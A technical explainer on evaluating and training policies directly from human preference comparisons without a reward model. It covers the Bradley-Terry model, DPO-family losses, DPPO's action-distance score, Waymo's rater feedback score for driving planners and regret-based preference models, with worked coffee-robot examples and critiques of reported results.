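# Scoring policies by agreement with preference data without a reward model

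## What does it mean to score a policy by preference data?

Preference data record which of two examples of behaviour, or two answers to the same question, a person judged better. These judgements are useful when nobody can write down a good numerical measure of success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Engineers use the comparisons to train robots, game-playing programs and language models, and to find out which of several trained systems behaves best.

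The usual method first fits a reward model to the comparisons, which is a function that assigns a number to each action, stretch of behaviour or response. The alternative skips the reward model and scores a policy directly, by how well its choices agree with the choices people made.

A system's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy, and we can treat either each token (a word or piece of a word) or each whole response as an action.

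### Comparisons and hidden values

Suppose a household robot has to carry a full cup of coffee to a table. Viewers see two short clips with the same starting point. In one the robot moves slowly, in the other fast. Each clip is a segment, a short recorded stretch of states and actions:

$$\sigma = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_k, a_k)$$

A preference pair consists of two segments and a label for the preferred one. For a language model, the segments are two responses to the same prompt. If 100 viewers compare a slow clip with a fast one, for example, 73 might choose the slow clip and 27 the fast one.

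Real preference data is collected in much the same way. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to respond. They could also call the clips equally good, and the label then counted half for each, or call them impossible to compare, and the researchers then discarded the pair.

To get from choices to numbers, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every item has a hidden value $v$ and that the probability of preferring one item is the logistic function of the difference between the two values:

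$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v(A) - v(B))}}$$

Equal values give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 about 0.95. So the coffee viewers' answers correspond to a gap of 1 between slow and fast. The values 1 and 0 fit as well as 101 and 100, since the formula uses only the difference. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work in the same way, because the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

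The assumption that hidden values generate people's preferences is a strong one. If people prefer slow to medium, medium to fast and fast to slow, no set of hidden values can reproduce their answers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) therefore starts from the comparisons, whatever produced them, and proves that when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, fitting it gives the closest set of preference probabilities that hidden values could generate. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

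### The route through a reward model

The first step of the usual route is to fit a reward function $\hat r$. The hidden value of a segment becomes the sum of the rewards along it, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns into

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and the labels. Writing $\sigma^+$ for the preferred segment and $\sigma^-$ for the other, the loss is

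$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^+, \sigma^-)} \log \hat P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that this is ordinary logistic regression on differences of reward. The formulas stay the same for language models, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) write them out in that form in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*.

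In the second step the fitted function serves as a measuring instrument. One lets the policy act, applies $\hat r$ to what it does, and averages:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, a full run of states and actions that the policy $\pi$ produces. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for going slowly and 0 for going fast, and it goes slowly four times out of five, its average reward is 0.8.

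The subscript $\tau \sim \pi$ means that the average is over the policy's own behaviour, so somebody has to run the robot, simulate it or sample new responses. The policy may also reach states that no clip contains, such as one where half the coffee is on the floor. The reward model still returns a number there, but the comparisons do little to determine it.

### Scoring the policy directly

An agreement score is any number $S(\pi, D)$, computed from a policy $\pi$ and a set $D$ of preference pairs without a reward model, that rises as the policy favors the preferred items more. It typically needs only the policy's actions or probabilities on the recorded data.

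*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) adopts the definition that a policy satisfies a preference if it makes the preferred trajectory more probable than the other one. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each resulting state. After taking logarithms, the environment's part is a separate sum that is the same for every policy. Most scores drop this sum and keep the policy's part, $\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. This loses nothing if both trajectories start in the same state and each action has only one possible outcome. Otherwise, the score simplifies the survey's condition.

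Wirth and colleagues add that satisfying a preference is not enough, because the difference in probability can be vanishingly small, and that people's preferences can contradict one another. A usable score therefore has to take account of the size of the margin and to add up over many pairs. Most agreement scores do this in one common form:

$$S(\pi, D) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g\big(c(\pi, \sigma_i^+) - c(\pi, \sigma_i^-)\big)$$

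The function $c$ measures how close the policy is to an item, and $g$ is an increasing function that turns the margin into points. If $g$ is the logarithm of the logistic function, each pair contributes

$$\log \frac{e^{c(\pi, \sigma^+)}}{e^{c(\pi, \sigma^+)} + e^{c(\pi, \sigma^-)}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with closeness to the policy in the place of hidden value.

The pattern comes from contrastive learning, which is best known from image recognition. A network learns to place a picture (the anchor) near an altered copy of itself (the positive) and far from other pictures (the negatives). *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) applies this to behaviour, with the policy as the anchor, the preferred segment as the positive and the other segment as the negative. Its method, DPPO, measures closeness by the distance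 between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the sum of the policy's log-probabilities over the segment, discounting later steps. For language models, the usual measure is the log-ratio between the policy's probability and that of a reference policy, the model from which training started.

The coffee robot example shows how much the choice of $g$ matters. If closeness is the log-probability of the recorded action and there are only two actions, the logistic form reduces to the average logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the action the viewers chose. Three robots judged on the same 100 pairs compare as follows.

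| Probability of going slowly | Average reward | Share of pairs in which the viewer's choice is the more probable action | Logistic agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 73% | −0.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 73% | −0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 27% | −0.81 |

The reward model ranks the slowest robot first. The plain share of pairs is the same for the two slower robots. The logistic score ranks the slowest robot last, below one that hurries more than half the time, because 27 viewers chose the fast clip and the slowest robot gives that action a probability of only 0.05. The logistic score is highest for a policy that goes slowly 73% of the time, which matches the split among viewers. Halving closeness moves the peak to about 88%. So two measures of agreement with the same data can rank the same policies differently.

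### Ranking policies and training them

We can rank finished policies by computing an agreement score for each one on the same pairs. The score can also serve as a training objective, which an algorithm increases by adjusting one policy's parameters. Both uses may share the same formula, but they require the score to have different properties.

For ranking, $g$ can be a step function that gives one point for a pair on the right side and none otherwise. A step function does not work for training, because a small change in the parameters almost never changes the count and so gives no direction for updating them. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that several well-known training methods for language models replace the step with different smooth or piecewise-linear curves. In each, the loss is a convex function $f$ of the margin in log-ratios. A logistic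 curve gives DPO (Direct Preference Optimization, a different method from DPPO), a hinge gives SLiC, and a parabola gives IPO. This family of losses does not assume that the preferences come from a Bradley-Terry model or any other particular model.

Some of these curves have shapes that make sense only in training. The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even when every pair is already ranked correctly, so training can drive the margin towards infinity. The parabola is lowest at a fixed margin and rises beyond it, which keeps the policy near its reference. If the parabola were used for scoring, a policy would score worse for separating preferred from rejected responses by more than that margin, and beyond that point the parabola no longer meets the definition of an agreement score.

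Tang and colleagues also prove that the policy that minimises one of their losses is the best policy by the reward-model route, provided that the reward model was fitted with the same curve and that the objective is average reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the reference policy. The theorem does not establish how the other policies rank. With a coin-flipping reference robot and a penalty weight of 1, the penalised objective for the coffee task also peaks at 73%, but it gives the 95% robot 0.46 and the 40% robot 0.38, the reverse of their order under the logistic score. Someone choosing among finished policies, none of them optimal, therefore cannot rely on the theorem.

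### Early work, 2011 and 2012

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes a method meant to train swarm robots without a simulator. The robot demonstrates a policy, and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. An algorithm then fits a "policy return estimate" to the ranking, and the robot uses the estimate to search for the next policy to demonstrate. The estimate is a weighted sum, $J(\pi) = \langle w, \mu_\pi \rangle$, where $\mu_\pi$ lists the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster of similar sensor and motor readings. A ranking support vector machine fits the weights $w$ so that better-ranked policies score higher by a margin.

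The method thus still relies on a value fitted to the preferences, so Wirth and colleagues class it with methods that learn a utility function. But both the judgements and the scores apply to whole policies. In a simulated maze, where a rule based on closeness to the goal replaced the expert, the robot reached the target after an average of 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 when the search used only the rankings. The saving disappeared when Akrour and colleagues fitted the estimate to the weights of the robot's neural network instead of to its behaviour, which is a good early argument for computing such scores from what a policy does.

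A year later Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, removed the separate value. They supposed that the expert has a target policy in mind and, of two short trajectories from the same state, tends to pick the one that looks more like the target's behaviour. For a candidate policy with parameters $\theta$, the distance to a trajectory $\xi$ is

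$$d(\xi, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi' \sim \theta}\Big[\sum_t \|s_t - s'_t\| + \|a_t - a'_t\|\Big]$$

where $\xi'$ is a run of the candidate from the same starting state. The probability that the expert prefers $\xi_i$ to $\xi_j$ is then $\Phi\big((d(\xi_j, \theta) - d(\xi_i, \theta))/\sigma_r\big)$, with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the shape of the logistic, and $\sigma_r$ the amount of noise in the expert's answers. Multiplying these probabilities over all recorded pairs, together with a prior that disfavours large parameters, gives every candidate a score. A sampling algorithm searches for the highest.

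This is essentially the contrastive form, with negative distance as the measure of closeness. However, it needs more than recorded data, because each candidate policy has to run in a simulator from the start of each clip. The method recovered the target policy on all four control problems that Wilson and colleagues tried. Twenty-five randomly chosen queries were enough for swinging a two-link robot into a handstand. For driving an underpowered car out of a valley, 50 carefully selected queries worked as well as more than 500 random ones.

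The expert in these experiments was a program with access to the target, and it answered according to the same model the learner assumed. The results show that the inference works if that assumption is true, but they don't show whether it works with people. Christiano and colleagues raised this doubt in 2017, and Wirth and colleagues added that a meaningful distance between trajectories is hard to define in many domains. Christiano and colleagues describe the distance to the target as a kind of reward function, while Wirth and colleagues count the method as learning a policy directly. The second reading fits better here because the number assigned to a trajectory comes from the candidate policy itself, and no further function is fitted to produce it.

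### Reasons for leaving out the reward model

An and colleagues doubt that a sum of rewards describes how people judge a clip, since a viewer may attend to one part and ignore the rest. In a simulated hopping task, they found that a reward model learned from preferences often failed to follow the true reward. They argue that preferences are easier to predict because the data contain labels for preferences but not for rewards. Hejna and colleagues also object to the sum of rewards, because they think people judge by regret, or how far a clip's actions fall short of the best available. They also point out that adding a constant to both scores changes nothing in the Bradley-Terry model, so scores of 101 and 100 fit the data as well as 1 and 0. A policy's scores can't be shifted this way because its probabilities must add up to one.

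Other reasons are practical. Optimising a policy against a learned reward means using reinforcement learning, where gradient estimates are noisy and value estimates are sometimes unstable. Tang and colleagues note that direct methods avoid the computation needed to sample from the model during training, and *RoDiF* (2026), on fine-tuning robot policies, also cites reduced computation as a motive for using reward-free methods. These advantages matter mainly to people who train policies. Someone who ranks finished policies has no reinforcement learning to avoid, but still avoids the fresh runs or samples needed to estimate average reward.

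Some researchers recognise the problems with reward models but still use them. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in some problems, a policy chosen greedily by the standard fitted reward can stay a fixed amount below the best policy no matter how many comparisons are collected. They therefore estimate the reward more pessimistically for actions that the data cover poorly. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, identify over-optimisation of learned rewards as one of two main causes of wasted human feedback when policies learn from a fixed dataset. They still keep the two steps so that they can use established reinforcement learning algorithms, and they give less weight to future rewards where their value estimates disagree most.

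## How does a score built on action distances work?

For a robot, a natural measure of closeness is the distance between the command the policy would give in a recorded state and the command recorded there. An and colleagues build DPPO's score on this distance. Because the score only uses the policy's commands at recorded states, it needs no simulator, unlike Wilson and colleagues' distance.

### From single actions to a score

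The calculation starts with a single recorded state $s$ and action $a$. The distance between the policy and this step is the expected Euclidean distance between the policy's action $\tilde a$ and the recorded one:

$$d_{sa}(\pi, s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)} \big[ \|\tilde a - a\|_2 \big]$$

Suppose the coffee robot's action consists of a forward speed and a turning speed, and the recorded action is (0.3, 0.4). A policy that stands still, with action (0, 0), is at a distance of 0.5. A policy that picks (0, 0) or (0.6, 0.8) with equal probability is also at a distance of 0.5, even though its average action is the recorded one. Randomness can therefore worsen a policy's score. An and colleagues trained deterministic policies after finding that deterministic and random policies performed equally well, but anyone who scores trained policies has to decide whether to keep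 their randomness.

Averaging over the steps of a segment gives the policy-segment distance:

$$d(\pi, \sigma) = \frac{1}{k+1} \sum_{t=0}^{k} d_{sa}(\pi, s_t, a_t)$$

The average gives every step the same weight. A policy that copies three steps exactly and misses the fourth by 2 has the same distance as one that misses all four by 0.5, even if the cup tips over at the fourth step. An and colleagues object to summed rewards because viewers may attend to only part of a clip, and that objection applies to this average too. They chose the Euclidean distance and the mean for simplicity, but their definition allows other choices.

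Changing the units can also change how the score ranks policies, just as halving closeness moved the peak in the coffee example. If an engineer records speeds in centimetres per second instead of metres per second, every distance grows a hundredfold.

The last step uses negative distance as closeness in the logistic form of the score. Writing $d^+$ for the distance to the preferred segment and $d^-$ for the distance to the other, the score for one pair is

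$$s = \log \frac{e^{-d^+}}{e^{-d^+} + e^{-d^-}} = -\log\big(1 + e^{\,d^+ - d^-}\big)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{-d^+}$ gives the second form. Equal distances give a score of −0.69, and the score approaches 0 as the policy moves to the preferred side. For a tie, each of the two possible orders counts half.

The second form depends only on the difference $d^+ - d^-$, so adding the same amount to both distances doesn't change the score. An and colleagues recognise this as a drawback, because a policy can drift away from even the preferred segments without penalty. The drawback follows exactly from the formula above, but they illustrate it with an approximation, $s \approx \max\{0, d^+ - d^-\}$, which lacks a minus sign. As printed, it would give the highest scores to the policies that agree least. The correct version is $-\max\{0, d^+ - d^-\}$, which is still off by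 up to 0.69 when the distances are nearly equal.

### Penalising distance from both segments

The remedy is to multiply the distance to the rejected segment by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$s_\lambda = -\log\big(1 + e^{\,d^+ - \lambda d^-}\big)$$

If both distances grow by $\alpha$, the exponent becomes

$$(d^+ + \alpha) - \lambda(d^- + \alpha) = d^+ - \lambda d^- + (1 - \lambda)\alpha$$

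It has grown by $(1-\lambda)\alpha$, so the score falls. A general drift lowers the score more when $\lambda$ is smaller. At $\lambda = 1$ the score is the same as the plain score, and at $\lambda = 0$ the rejected segment has no effect.

| Distance to preferred segment | Distance to rejected segment | Plain score | Score with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.44 | −0.60 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.44 | −0.85 |
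| 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.74 | −0.80 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.18 | −0.40 |

The first two policies have the same plain score, and $\lambda$ separates them. The third policy is closer to the rejected segment than to the preferred one, so it goes against the viewer's preference. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it still scores higher than the second policy, which matches the viewer's preference but is far from both segments. The corrected score therefore measures both agreement with the viewer and closeness to the recorded data. This is useful in training because it keeps the policy near recorded behaviour. When finished policies are compared, however, a higher score may reflect resemblance to the recorded data more than agreement with the viewers.

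When both actions were taken in the same state, $\lambda$ solves the problem completely. Say that viewers preferred a forward speed of 0.2 to one of 0.6. Under the plain score, a robot that reverses at a speed of 1 does as well as one that drives at 0.2, because its distances are 1.2 and 1.6 instead of 0 and 0.4, and the difference is the same. In general, if the two recorded actions are $D$ apart, the triangle inequality gives $d^- \le d^+ + D$, and hence

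$$d^+ - \lambda d^- \ge (1-\lambda)\,d^+ - \lambda D$$

For any $\lambda$ below 1, the right-hand side is smallest when $d^+ = 0$. Copying the preferred action attains that minimum, so no other action scores higher.

### Segments that visit different states

Two clips rarely stay in the same states for long. Once their states differ, the policy's actions in one clip's states no longer constrain its actions in the other's, so the argument from the triangle inequality fails. The score is then highest for a policy that copies the preferred clip's actions and, in the rejected clip's states, chooses actions as far as possible from the recorded ones.

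In a rejected clip, the coffee robot might reach the edge of a rug and steer slightly left, at 0.1 on a scale from −1 (full right) to 1 (full left). The action farthest from 0.1 is full right. No viewer has seen a robot turn full right at the rug, and the viewers may have rejected the clip only because the robot was going too fast. The score still rises as the policy steers further right. In the table, increasing the distance from the rejected segment from 0.8 to 1.8 raises the plain score from −0.44 to −0.18 and the corrected score from −0.60 to −0.40. A smaller $\lambda$ weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

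During training, other comparisons can counteract it. A segment may lose one pair and win the next, and then the same actions repel the policy in one case and attract it in the other. Suppose a segment wins a share $p$ of its pairs, and that the slope of the logistic curve is about the same in all of them. The attraction is then proportional to $p$ and the repulsion to $\lambda(1-p)$, so on balance the segment attracts the policy if

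$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

This threshold is one third for $\lambda = 0.5$, which An and colleagues used for the walking and running tasks, and one eleventh for $\lambda = 0.1$, which they used for the two manipulation tasks. By this estimate, their method with $\lambda = 0.1$ comes close to imitating everything except the worst segments. The estimate holds only if each segment appears in many comparisons, which a few hundred human labels can't provide.

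### Labels from a preference predictor

An and colleagues therefore generate more labels. They assume a small labelled dataset $D_{\text{pref}}$ and a much larger unlabelled one $D$, and train a network to predict which of two segments a person would prefer. DPPO then draws pairs of segments from $D$, labels them with this predictor and adjusts the policy to raise its score on those pairs.

The predictor is a transformer adapted from the GPT-2 architecture. Its training loss has two parts:

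$$\ell = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \hat P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-)\big]}_{\text{correct labels}} + \nu\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(\hat P(\sigma \succ \sigma') - 0.5)^2\big]}_{\text{smoothness}}$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, written here without ties. The second term concerns pairs of segments $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ from the same recording, with one shifted in time by a random amount. In the experiments the segments were 100 steps long and the shift had a standard deviation of 20 steps, so the two usually overlapped heavily. A person could hardly tell them apart, so the term pulls the predicted preference towards one half. An and colleagues found that without this term the prediction could vary widely between nearly identical segments.

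A hard threshold turns each prediction into a label, so a predicted probability of 0.51 has the same effect as one of 0.99. The printed formula sets the label to 1 when the first segment has a predicted probability above 0.5 of being preferred. But elsewhere in the paper, a label of 1 means that the second segment won, so the inequality appears to be reversed. The formula as printed would train the policy towards the segments predicted to lose, which would be hard to reconcile with the reported results.

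The predictor is a learned model of human judgement, and it can be wrong in the same way as a reward model. A reward model for control divides credit for a segment among its steps, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adds up those rewards. DPPO's predictor instead compares whole segments, and DPPO trains the policy only on which segment won. The difference is smaller than the paper's title suggests, because the network reduces its input to a preference score, and in the language-model experiment An and colleagues use the predictor's output directly as a reward for the competing method.

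The score measures agreement with people if it is computed on human labels, and agreement with the predictor if it is computed on labels the predictor generated. The formula works on the human pairs alone, so someone ranking finished policies can leave the predictor out.

### Results of training on the score

An and colleagues tested DPPO on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for reinforcement learning without new interaction. The Gym tasks require simulated bodies to move forward without falling. In the pen task, a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom manipulates a pen, and in Kitchen, a robot arm must open a microwave, move a kettle and do two other jobs in order. Each dataset had 100 to 500 human preference labels. Some of the labels were already public, but the researchers labelled the data for HalfCheetah, one of the Gym bodies, themselves.

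The main comparison was with Preference Transformer, a reward model, combined with either CQL (Conservative Q-Learning) or IQL (Implicit Q-Learning), two reinforcement learning algorithms that train on recorded data. The table gives average returns over five training runs, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

| Tasks | Reward model + CQL | Reward model + IQL | DPPO | CQL with true rewards | IQL with true rewards |
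|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym (six datasets) | 62.2 | 67.8 | 78.8 | 85.1 | 82.7 |
| Pen (two) | 25.0 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Kitchen (two) | 13.2 | 44.1 | 51.0 | 11.8 | 54.7 |

DPPO scored higher than both reward-model combinations on seven of the ten datasets and trailed by less than two points on the other three. Its returns also varied less. On one Hopper dataset, its return was 107.2 with a standard deviation of 5.2, while the reward model with IQL had a return of 67.8 with a standard deviation of 32.3.

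Two results in the appendices qualify these findings. When An and colleagues added their smoothness term to the reward model, the Kitchen average with IQL rose from 44.1 to 49.4, which closed most of the gap to DPPO. On the pen task, the same change closed only 3.8 points of a 27.7-point gap. They also compared DPPO with a much simpler method that imitates the best tenth of the recorded trajectories. They write that DPPO won on all tasks, but their table shows the simpler method ahead on one Kitchen dataset, 53.4 to 49.4.

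An and colleagues attribute DPPO's advantage largely to errors in reward models. Their main evidence is a plot of one reward model in one environment, the simulated hopping task Hopper, where predicted rewards don't match true rewards. The mismatch may not be an error, because people who judge a hopping robot may look at its balance and posture, which the task's reward formula weighs differently. The paper also has no matching plot of DPPO's score against true returns. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, drew similar plots for a box-closing task. Their estimates followed the true rewards more closely after they placed segments in a ranked list and changed the formula that links rewards to preferences, so at least part of the problem can be fixed within the reward-model approach.

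Two of An and colleagues' results also suggest another cause. In one experiment, a program replaced the human judges and always preferred the segment with the higher total reward. This made the assumption behind the reward model, that preferences follow summed rewards, correct, but DPPO still did better on average. On the pen task, DPPO also beat algorithms that had the true rewards, so inaccurate rewards can't fully explain its advantage there. An and colleagues suspect that estimating values is difficult when an action has 24 dimensions. If so, the advantage comes from avoiding reinforcement learning and would not carry over to ranking.

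The ablations varied $\lambda$ and the weight $\nu$ of the smoothness term on a single Hopper dataset. Performance depended on having both, but was not very sensitive to their exact values. On two Hopper datasets, DPPO stayed ahead at every number of labels tested. With 200 labels on one of them, the robot trained using the reward model with IQL stood still.

A small experiment applied the method to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The predictor was trained on 161,000 human comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The policy produced two responses to each prompt, the predictor chose between them, and a penalty for KL divergence from the original model replaced $\lambda$. The paper doesn't explain what distance between actions means for text. On 300 prompts, human judges preferred the trained model to the original 69.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a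 model trained using the same predictor and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The difference is smaller than its standard error of about four points.

An and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model noise in the labels and ignores how confident the predictor is. A more important gap for evaluation is that every experiment measures a policy's performance after training on the score. They report no test, in the paper or its appendices, of whether the score ranks a fixed set of policies in the same order as their returns. Good training results show that raising the score, together with the predictor and the regularisers, can lead to a good policy, but not that the better of two existing policies gets the higher score.

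### Retests on other tasks

Even as a training method, DPPO has done much worse elsewhere. Choi and colleagues avoided D4RL because some algorithms learn good policies from its data even when the rewards are random or negative, so it is a poor test of how much the preferences contribute. They instead built a new dataset from the experience of agents still learning the simulated robot-arm tasks in Meta-World.

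With 500 preference labels, DPPO succeeded in an average of 15% of attempts across eight tasks, while a policy trained with a simple reward model succeeded in 40%. DPPO did worse on seven of the eight tasks, and on all eight with 1,000 labels. IQL with the true rewards averaged 86%, so the recorded data were good enough to learn from. One possible reason for DPPO's poor results is the attraction towards middling segments described above. This does little harm if most recordings show competent behaviour, but more if many are failed attempts.

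Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, also used Meta-World, but without the large unlabelled dataset. Trained on 500 preferences, DPPO succeeded 9% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole and 1% at inserting a peg. Plain imitation of all recorded segments, good and bad, reached 58% and 48%. DPPO did worse than every other method on every task they tried. They point out that DPPO is designed to be used with unlabelled data, which it lacked here. Without that data, the score depends most directly on the given pairs. If a segment appears in only one pair and loses, nothing counteracts the repulsion, and the policy learns to do something else in those states but gets no indication of what. They did not test whether this caused the failures.

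Their study also compared two ways of training a policy from the same preferences and measured how well each policy's probabilities reproduced an expert policy's ordering of segments. One method gave a mean rank correlation of 0.22 and a success rate of 78%, while the other gave 0.05 and a success rate of 63% to 67%, depending on the network. This result is more relevant to ranking, since the method with higher agreement also performed better, but it covers only two training methods and uses probabilities instead of distances.

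### Rated trajectories in driving

Researchers on self-driving cars use the rater feedback score (RFS), which also measures distance to judged behaviour but relies on ratings. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, a self-driving car company, introduced it in *WOD-E2E*. It applies to policies that plan the car's path for the next five seconds from camera images. The paper's dataset contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling over in front of the car.

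For each situation, software proposes a range of paths, and trained raters choose three and grade them from 0 to 10. Every path starts with 10 points. The raters deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They may deduct more if several faults occur together. At least one of the three must be acceptable, which means a grade of 6 or more.

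The score compares the planned position with each rated path at three and at five seconds. Around each path lies a rectangular trust region. At normal speeds and three seconds ahead, it allows an error of 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road, and at five seconds 1.8 and 7.2 metres. The limits shrink to half for slow cars. If $r$ is the rating of a path and $x$ is the larger of the two errors, each divided by its limit, the plan earns

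$$r \times 0.1^{\max(x - 1,\, 0)}$$

A plan inside the trust region of a path rated 10 gets the full 10 points. At 1.2 times the region's limit it gets 6.3, and at 1.4 times about 4. Xu and colleagues take the highest value over the three rated paths, average over the two time points, and raise any result below 4 to 4.

Ratings contain information that preference pairs lack. If a rater gives two paths 3 and 2, and two others 10 and 9, the preference labels are the same in both cases. DPPO's score can be just as high for a policy that copies the path rated 3 as for one that copies the path rated 10, but RFS distinguishes between these policies. RFS also compares all plans from the same starting scene, so a policy can't raise its score by acting strangely in states that appear only in a rejected example. However, raters need a shared scale and detailed rules to give ratings, while for preferences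 they only have to pick the better of two paths.

RFS gives a fixed 4 points to behaviour that no rater judged, so a plan already far from all three paths gains nothing by moving further away. The official challenge rules, in Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, differ from the paper in two details. First, they use the rating of the closest path instead of the highest value over all three. A plan within the limits of a path rated 5, but at 1.2 times the limit from one rated 10, would get 5 under these rules and 6.3 in the paper. Second, they apply the minimum of 4 only to plans outside every trust region. Read literally, the rules give 2 points to a plan that follows a path rated 2, and 4 points if it leaves that path for one that no rater has seen. This restores a milder form of the incentive to move towards unjudged behaviour.

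Xu and colleagues tested RFS on successive versions of one planner, each expected to be better than the last. Training on rare situations, adding more cameras and sampling several plans raised the score in steps from 7.14 to 7.39. They also found that RFS was only mildly related to plain distance error among 19 submitted planners, and one of the best planners by distance had one of the lower RFS values. This shows that using the ratings changes the ranking, but it doesn't show that the new ranking is better.

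The supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), provides more direct evidence. In a simulator where other road users reacted, the car followed fixed trajectories with RFS values, and the researchers recorded collisions, departures from the road and progress. RFS picked the same best trajectory as these measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for distance error. The test compares trajectories within a scene, not policies. If the trajectories were the raters' own, the result mostly confirms that the raters judged well and provides little evidence about how well RFS scores plans that lie between or beyond the rated paths.

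Scores on recorded scenes may not predict how a planner drives over longer stretches, because its own decisions lead to situations that the recordings don't contain. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared such scores with results from simulated driving. Distance to the recorded path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with driving performance, which was not statistically significant. PDMS, a score that includes collisions and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, although some systems still ranked differently in simulation. The comparison did not include RFS. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives two reasons for such disagreements that are relevant to RFS. Scores on recorded scenes often penalise valid alternatives, a problem that RFS reduces by accepting several paths. They also test the planner only in states that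 the recorded driver reached, and this is still true of RFS. Xu and colleagues accept this limitation because realistic simulation of camera images requires too much computation.

RFS remains in use for ranking planners. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists hidden-test scores of 7.856 for FROST-Drive and 7.84 for SimWAM among the best published results, a gap of 0.016 on a ten-point scale. Some developers also train planners on RFS. Poutine, which used RFS as its reinforcement learning reward, scored 7.986, while AutoVLA, which used distance error, scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of reward, although the two planners also differed in their training data and in how they reasoned about a scene. Poutine's score is weaker evidence of good driving than the same score from a planner not trained on RFS, since some of the gain may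 be specific to the metric.

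## How does a model of regret turn log-probabilities into a score?

An and colleagues chose their distance because it was simple, while Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) derives its measure of closeness from the assumption that people judge segments by regret. If that assumption is right, it is natural to score a segment by adding up the policy's log-probabilities, which for many robot policies are again distances.

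### Two accounts of what people compare

Suppose the coffee robot is five steps from the table and gets a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives. In one clip it takes two steps towards the table, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so if preferences followed summed reward, viewers would split evenly between them, which seems unlikely.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a pair like this to argue that people compare regret. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the total if it first has to take action $a$. The regret of a segment is

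$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

If each action has only one possible outcome, the values of the states in between cancel, and the regret becomes

$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the approaching clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the other. With negative regret as the hidden value, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98% of viewers will prefer the approaching clip. Hejna and colleagues give a starker case, in which the only reward is at the goal. All segments that fall short of it then have a total reward of zero, whichever way they were heading.

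The two accounts also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket brings a high reward, but it was still a poor decision, and a regret model scores it as one. The accounts agree if both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions, so the choice between the accounts matters mainly for control tasks.

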